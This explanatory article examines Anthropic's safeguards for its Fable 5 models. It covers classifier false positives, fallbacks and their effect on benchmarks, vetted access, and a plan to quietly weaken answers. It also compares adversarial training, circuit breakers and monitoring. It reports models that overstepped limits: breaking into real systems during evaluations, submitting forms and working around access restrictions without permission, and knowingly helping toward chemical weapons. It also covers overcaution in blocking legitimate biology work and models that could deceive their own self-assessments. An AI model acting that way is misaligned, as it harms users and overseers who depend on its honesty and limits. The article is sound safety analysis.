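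The argument is convincing for borderline requests because, as Anthropic points out, dangerous and useful work in biology can look identical. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. But a question about mitochondria is far from borderline, and a malicious user could find the answer in a school textbook.

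Anthropic did not yet have a precise biology classifier, and its better defense is that waiting for one would have delayed Fable 5 for everybody by weeks or months. That seems reasonable, since programmers got the new model early and biologists kept the models they already had. But the early filter was closer to banning biology as a subject than to blocking only dangerous requests and those close to them.

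### What the fixes changed

In the first change after the launch, Anthropic added a classifier against the technique in the Amazon report to get Fable 5 back online after the export controls. It acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. Closing a gap that Anthropic itself considered minor therefore made the model less useful to programmers.

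In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier on a rewritten constitution that internal and outside experts had commented on, and biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. The change mainly helped patients, students and clinicians. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) likewise reported that the dual-use work remained off limits.

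The rewrite is good evidence for the constitutional method, because the team fixed a large problem within two months by editing rules and retraining. Anthropic says the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use content but published no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from more accurate classification and how much from a looser standard for blocking.

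Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says its new cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer false positives. Later, the post describes the figure as about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, which is a different measure. Part of the drop came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's filters had blocked. Allowing these requests reduces interventions even if the classifier is no more accurate than before. Requests for penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for vulnerabilities still go to an Opus model.

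### Effects on benchmark scores

Fallbacks also make it hard to measure how good Fable 5 is. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a log entry separate from the answer. Independent testers had to search the logs to learn which model had done each task, then decide whether to score the model or the product that customers get.

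Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with the safeguards on. When they interrupted a task, the model scored zero for it in OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, while in most other benchmarks an Opus model finished it. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards, so comparing the two shows roughly how much the stricter safeguards lower scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Some of that gap may be noise, but five points is a substantial loss on a test of ordinary technical work.

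### Vetted access, and who decides

Anthropic's long-term solution for professionals is to verify who they are. It exempted some users from its earlier weapons classifiers after manually vetting their organizations and information security. It now runs a Cyber Verification Program for defensive security work and a Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, researchers and security teams can apply through these programs for more advanced capabilities.

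Vetting avoids the threshold trade-off by using information that isn't in the conversation. A toxicologist and a poisoner may type the same question, and no classifier can tell them apart from the question alone. But vetting favors people backed by institutions. IntuitionLabs, an AI vendor, describes the life-sciences program as invite-only, and only a set of US organizations could use Mythos 5.1 when it launched. A vaccine researcher abroad or an independent security tester would have had to use the fallback.

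These people bear most of the harm from false positives, while everyone benefits from preventing an attack. Anthropic also loses business when it turns customers away, which gives it a reason to fix the problem. Yet it writes the rules, sets the cut-offs and estimates the danger that justifies them. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review of Anthropic's judgment on Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks, criticizes that last step. It notes that Anthropic gave outside testers a near-final version of the model to assess other risks, such as autonomy, but disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological ones. The reviewers ask for outside verification, which would also help blocked users because the case for blocking them depends on the size of that risk.

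### Limits that users couldn't see

Users can complain about a false positive only if they know it happened. On most flagged requests, users of Fable 5 were told that another model was answering. For requests that seemed aimed at developing frontier language models, Anthropic planned to weaken the answers without telling users. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

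The plan appeared on page 13 of the system card, which Fortune (2026) says ran to 319 pages. AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile", as quoted in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic's reason for secrecy was that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust. This is true, and a tighter filter would probably also catch more harmless requests. But a user who gets a quietly weakened answer can't contest it or switch to another tool, and has to wonder whether every other poor answer was weakened too. Nobody outside the company could have checked the 0.03% figure either.

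Within two days of the launch, Anthropic said it would make these safeguards visible and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals entirely.

The suspicion persisted into November, when some users again accused Claude of sabotaging machine-learning work, Pearl (2026) reports in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*. Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research while the model is in use, and attributed some complaints to Claude sticking too rigidly to rules it had made for itself during long tasks. He added that Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI-research skills in training, leaving it roughly as capable in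 that area as Claude Opus 5.5.

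## What can an outside filter not do, and how does it compare with changing the model itself?

Anthropic limited Fable 5.2's AI-research skills by changing the model in training instead of filtering its inputs and outputs. In tests so far, filters have stopped far more jailbreaks than ordinary refusal training, and developers can update filters much faster. But a filter does not protect a copy of the model that runs without it, and it gives only partial protection when the model, rather than the user, is the source of the problem.

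### Training against attacks

Adversarial training is a tougher form of refusal training. Developers search for attacks that work on the model, train it to refuse them, and repeat. The usual way to write the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{a \in A}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(a(x)),\ \text{refusal}\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $a(x)$ is that request after an attack alters it, and $A$ is the set of attacks the developer can search. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the model $f_\theta$ complies. The inner maximization finds the attack that works best on the current model, and the outer minimization adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ until that attack fails.

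The weakness is in $A$, because nobody can search every possible prompt, and a model can learn to resist the attacks in the set without learning to resist others. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tested Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, after adversarial training against one automated attack. That attack succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 89% on a refusal-trained Mistral, but a different attack still succeeded 69% of the time on the adversarially trained model.

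In preliminary experiments at Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned a model on successful red-teaming attacks, but the resistance it gained didn't reliably carry over, for example from ordinary text to code. They give this as a reason for turning to classifiers.

### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues proposed a different change to the model, called circuit breaking. The method disrupts the internal activity that produces a harmful answer, whatever attack triggered it, rather than teaching the model to refuse particular attacks.

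They fine-tune a copy of the model and keep the original frozen for comparison. Let $h_{\text{orig}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ be the internal representations (the activations at chosen layers) of the original and the copy. On harmful text $x_s$ the copy is trained with a rerouting loss, and on harmless text $x_r$ with a retain loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_s=\text{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\,h_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r=\lVert h_{\text{orig}}(x_r)-h_{\text{new}}(x_r)\rVert_2$$

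The cosine is 1 when two representations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so minimizing the rerouting loss turns the copy's representation of harmful text away from its original direction. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the loss doesn't push the representation past a right angle. The retain loss is the distance between the original's and the copy's representations of harmless text, and minimizing it preserves the copy's ordinary behavior. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with the two losses weighted equally.

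Zou and colleagues often deleted the request from their harmful training examples and trained on the harmful answer alone. If the request were included, a model that already refuses well would refuse it and never enter the state they wanted to disrupt.

Their results on Mistral were striking at the time:

| Measure | Refusal training | Adversarial training | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of the attack used in adversarial training | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
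| Success of the most effective attack | 95.0% | 68.7% | 23.3% |
| Average success over ten test settings | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |
| Score on MT-Bench, a test of following instructions | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |

The adversarially trained model also had different earlier training, so adversarial training may not explain all of its drop on MT-Bench. On Llama 3 8B, another small model, circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8%. Benchmark scores barely changed, but false positives on WildChat conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, which would make the model worse for ordinary users.

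In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) soon reported a 100% success rate against these models, using a stronger attack that requires access to the model's internals. Schwinn concluded that the original claims may be overstated.

Circuit breakers also require someone to list the harms in advance. When Zou and colleagues trained versions on single categories of harm, each version best resisted attacks in categories close to its own. A classifier constitution is also a list of harms, and Sharma and colleagues note that data generated from one could train circuit breakers too. The constitutional method and the outside filter are separate ideas, although Anthropic introduced them together.

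### How a separate filter compares

Keeping the safeguard separate from the model makes it much easier to change. Anthropic had a new classifier ready 18 days after the export controls on Fable 5, without retraining the model. A separate filter also lets one model serve different groups, as it does with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If Anthropic had trained the dangerous skills out, vetted researchers would have lost access to them too.

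A classifier can't determine who is typing or why, so it can't distinguish a toxicologist from a poisoner who asks the same question. Changing the model doesn't solve this, because the model has only the same text to go on, though a large model may interpret that text better than a small filter does.

For a direct comparison, Sharma and colleagues took a random 10% of the prompts from their first bounty and ran them on four setups, with the bounty's half-detail pass mark:

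| Setup | Attack success | As a share of the helpful-only rate |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | About 16% | 100% |
| With refusal training | About 14% | 88% |
| With an input classifier added | 2% | 13% |
| With both classifiers | 0.5% | 3% |

The helpful-only rate is so low probably because participants changed the questions too much, while the grader still checked for facts from the original ones. Most of these prompts would have been useless to an attacker even without a defense.

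The last column, calculated from their figures, corrects for this. It closely matches the automated test, which used only attacks that had worked on a helpful-only model. Of those attacks, 86% got past refusal training and under 5% got past the classifiers as well. The match is partly luck, because the two tests covered different subjects and graded answers differently. Still, both suggest that refusal training stops only about one in eight attacks that would otherwise work, while the classifiers stop nearly all of them.

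The prototype's high refusal rate makes the classifiers look better here, but a bigger limitation is that ordinary refusal training is a weak baseline. Sharma and colleagues did not test adversarial training or circuit breakers on these prompts, and wrote only that it was "unclear" whether methods based on a model's internals could match classifiers on their own.

Zou and colleagues compared circuit breakers with probes, which are closer to a filter. They trained the probes on the same data, set them to stop an answer at any token that looked harmful, and matched the false-positive rates. On Llama 3, attacks succeeded 32.6% of the time with refusal training alone, 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural network probe, and 3.1% with circuit breakers. Changing the model's internals worked better than monitoring them, but monitoring gave most of the benefit. The attackers didn't know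 about the probes or try to defeat them, so the real gap could be larger. But Anthropic's 2026 system backs up its probe with a trained classifier, a combination Zou and colleagues didn't test. To settle the question, the same attackers would have to try to break each defense on the same current model, at equal false-positive rates.

### Why developers can combine them

Developers can combine refusal training with an outside filter, so that an attacker has to get past both and still end up with a usable answer. If each layer misses 10% of attacks, only 1% get through both when the misses are independent, but the full 10% get through when both layers miss the same attacks.

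Real layers fall somewhere in between. A separately trained classifier has a decent chance of catching what the guarded model misses, because persuading the model to comply doesn't change the classifier's weights. For example, according to Anthropic, Pliny's attack on Fable 5 got the model to stop refusing, but the classifiers kept working.

Adding layers of defense also adds false positives. Two layers that each block 1% of harmless requests will together block almost 2% if they mostly err on different ones. Blocking that many is easier to justify when the filters guard against weapons than when they guard against milder harms.

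### When anyone can run the model

A filter protects only the traffic that passes through it, and its owner can leave it off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access through those platforms. Outside vendors vetted them, and Anthropic concedes in its report that many of these vendors could not have screened out the kind of person the classifiers are meant to stop.

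Anyone who downloads an open-weight model decides what software runs around it, so they can choose to leave the filter off. Refusal training and circuit breakers are part of the weights, but that person can remove them with further training. Downloading the model also gives them access to its internals, which Schwinn's attack needed and customers of a hosted model normally don't have.

A developer who wants protection to survive this can try to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, much longer than models with safeguards added afterwards, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

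The same approach would probably work less well for hacking, because a model that writes and debugs software well could infer much of the missing material.

Sharma and colleagues object that data filtering is less flexible than classifiers. If a developer discovers a new danger after training, it can rewrite a constitution in days, but removing the material from the training data requires retraining the model. They also note that "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, often leaves some of it behind.

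Whether filtering a closed model is worthwhile also depends on how far ahead of open models it is. If an unguarded open model can do the same thing, as Anthropic found when Kimi K2.7 reproduced the results in the Amazon report, the filter prevents very little. If the closed model is well ahead, the filter keeps its extra abilities from attackers until open models catch up, and defenders can use that time.

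People disagree about the size of the lead. In June, Anthropic said Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model. By August, a blogger at rud.is (2026) was arguing that "equally capable models like GLM 5.3 roam free" while Mythos 5 stayed invitation-only, though the blogger labels this as opinion. Even if that is true of hacking, it wouldn't show that open models have caught up in biology.

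### Misuse and the model's own aims

A more basic objection to filters is that they leave the model's aims unchanged. Blocking a request for nerve-agent instructions doesn't make the model less willing to answer it. If a model had harmful aims of its own, a filter wouldn't remove them.

The natural reply is that misuse is a separate risk and needs its own defense. A poisoner who lies convincingly can get help even from a model with excellent values. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also separates misuse by people from risks that begin with the model's own behavior, and it has commitments for both. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in a report on the risk that Anthropic's models act against the company's wishes, explain that the policy had so far taken effect mainly for misuse.

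The reply is right, but the two risks overlap. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) describes evaluations in which Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, while operating a computer, knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. The harmful aim came from the user, but the model was willing to help, and a filter could have blocked that help without changing the model's willingness to give it.

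A filter can also stop some harm that no user asked for, because an output classifier scores text the same way whoever wanted it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during evaluations, with their cyber safeguards deliberately switched off. Anthropic blames poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A cyber classifier might well have interrupted these attacks.

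Other misbehavior produces text that looks harmless. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and working around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee. Submitting a form is ordinary for an AI agent. It was wrong here because Claude didn't have permission, and a list of forbidden subjects doesn't cover that.

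In the first Constitutional Classifiers paper, Sharma and colleagues mention in passing that developers could update a constitution to cover misalignment, but they don't test the idea. It could plausibly work for actions that people can describe in advance, such as switching off a monitoring system. Anthropic already uses something similar. The misalignment chapter of its *Risk Report* (2026) includes "blocking classifiers in internal deployments" alongside sandboxing, which confines a model to an isolated environment.

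Extending the method further would be difficult. The rules would have to cover permissions as well as content, so the classifier would need to know what the user had authorized. Producing the synthetic examples would be a bigger problem, because nobody can reliably describe how a capable model would act if it were hiding its aims, whereas chemists know what a dangerous chemistry answer contains. A constitution would still be worth having because it could help contain known kinds of bad behavior, but it would not change the model's aims.

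Some safeguards have themselves prompted accusations of misalignment. In Understanding AI's account of the plan to secretly weaken Fable 5's answers, Nathan Lambert calls a model that does this without notifying him "categorically misaligned".

### When the model checks its own conversations

Anthropic's newest monitoring method drops the separation between filter and model. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe how Claude assesses the conversation after each reply, prompted by a short instruction. Claude states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation.

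The check takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and the system keeps the results in memory. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the work, reports that the extra computation is under 2% and that users don't see the assessment.

On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger model, prompted to act as a classifier, had flagged as potentially harmful. It flagged 94% of the high-priority ones, and both figures are at a 1% false-positive rate. These percentages measure agreement with another model, so harm that both models overlook doesn't count as a miss. 凤凰网 reports that Claude learned the task from examples written by Claude Mythos Preview, and could have inherited its blind spots.

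Self-assessment seems to use the model's general understanding. According to 凤凰网, the detection rate rose from about 16% in the smallest of four models to 96% in the largest, at the same false-positive rate. When the team left fraud out of the training examples, Claude still caught more than 80% of it. These results fit the online post *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, which argues that spotting misuse is itself a capability and that stronger models should catch subtler cases.

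Self-assessment is much less effective at blocking attacks in real time. 凤凰网 reports that blocking conversations based on self-assessment cut attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers learn from a block what to change before they try again. Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background and groups the flags by organization each day for its safety team. Zhang and colleagues say that it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. In one case, 凤凰网 says, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer.

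Self-assessment is less independent than an outside filter. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a small outside classifier is at least isolated from whatever persuaded the main model to cooperate. Self-assessment relies on the persuaded model to report itself, and works only if the attacker's framing wears off once the answer is finished. O'Shei expects developers to keep both kinds of check.

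A deceptive model would be a harder problem than one that had been persuaded to misbehave. 凤凰网 notes that a model that can mislead people in its answers can also mislead them in its self-assessments. Detecting misuse through self-assessment therefore depends on the model's honesty, which no outside filter can supply. Claude has already reported taking actions that users hadn't authorized, which is encouraging, but finding what it left out requires a monitor that doesn't rely on its reports.
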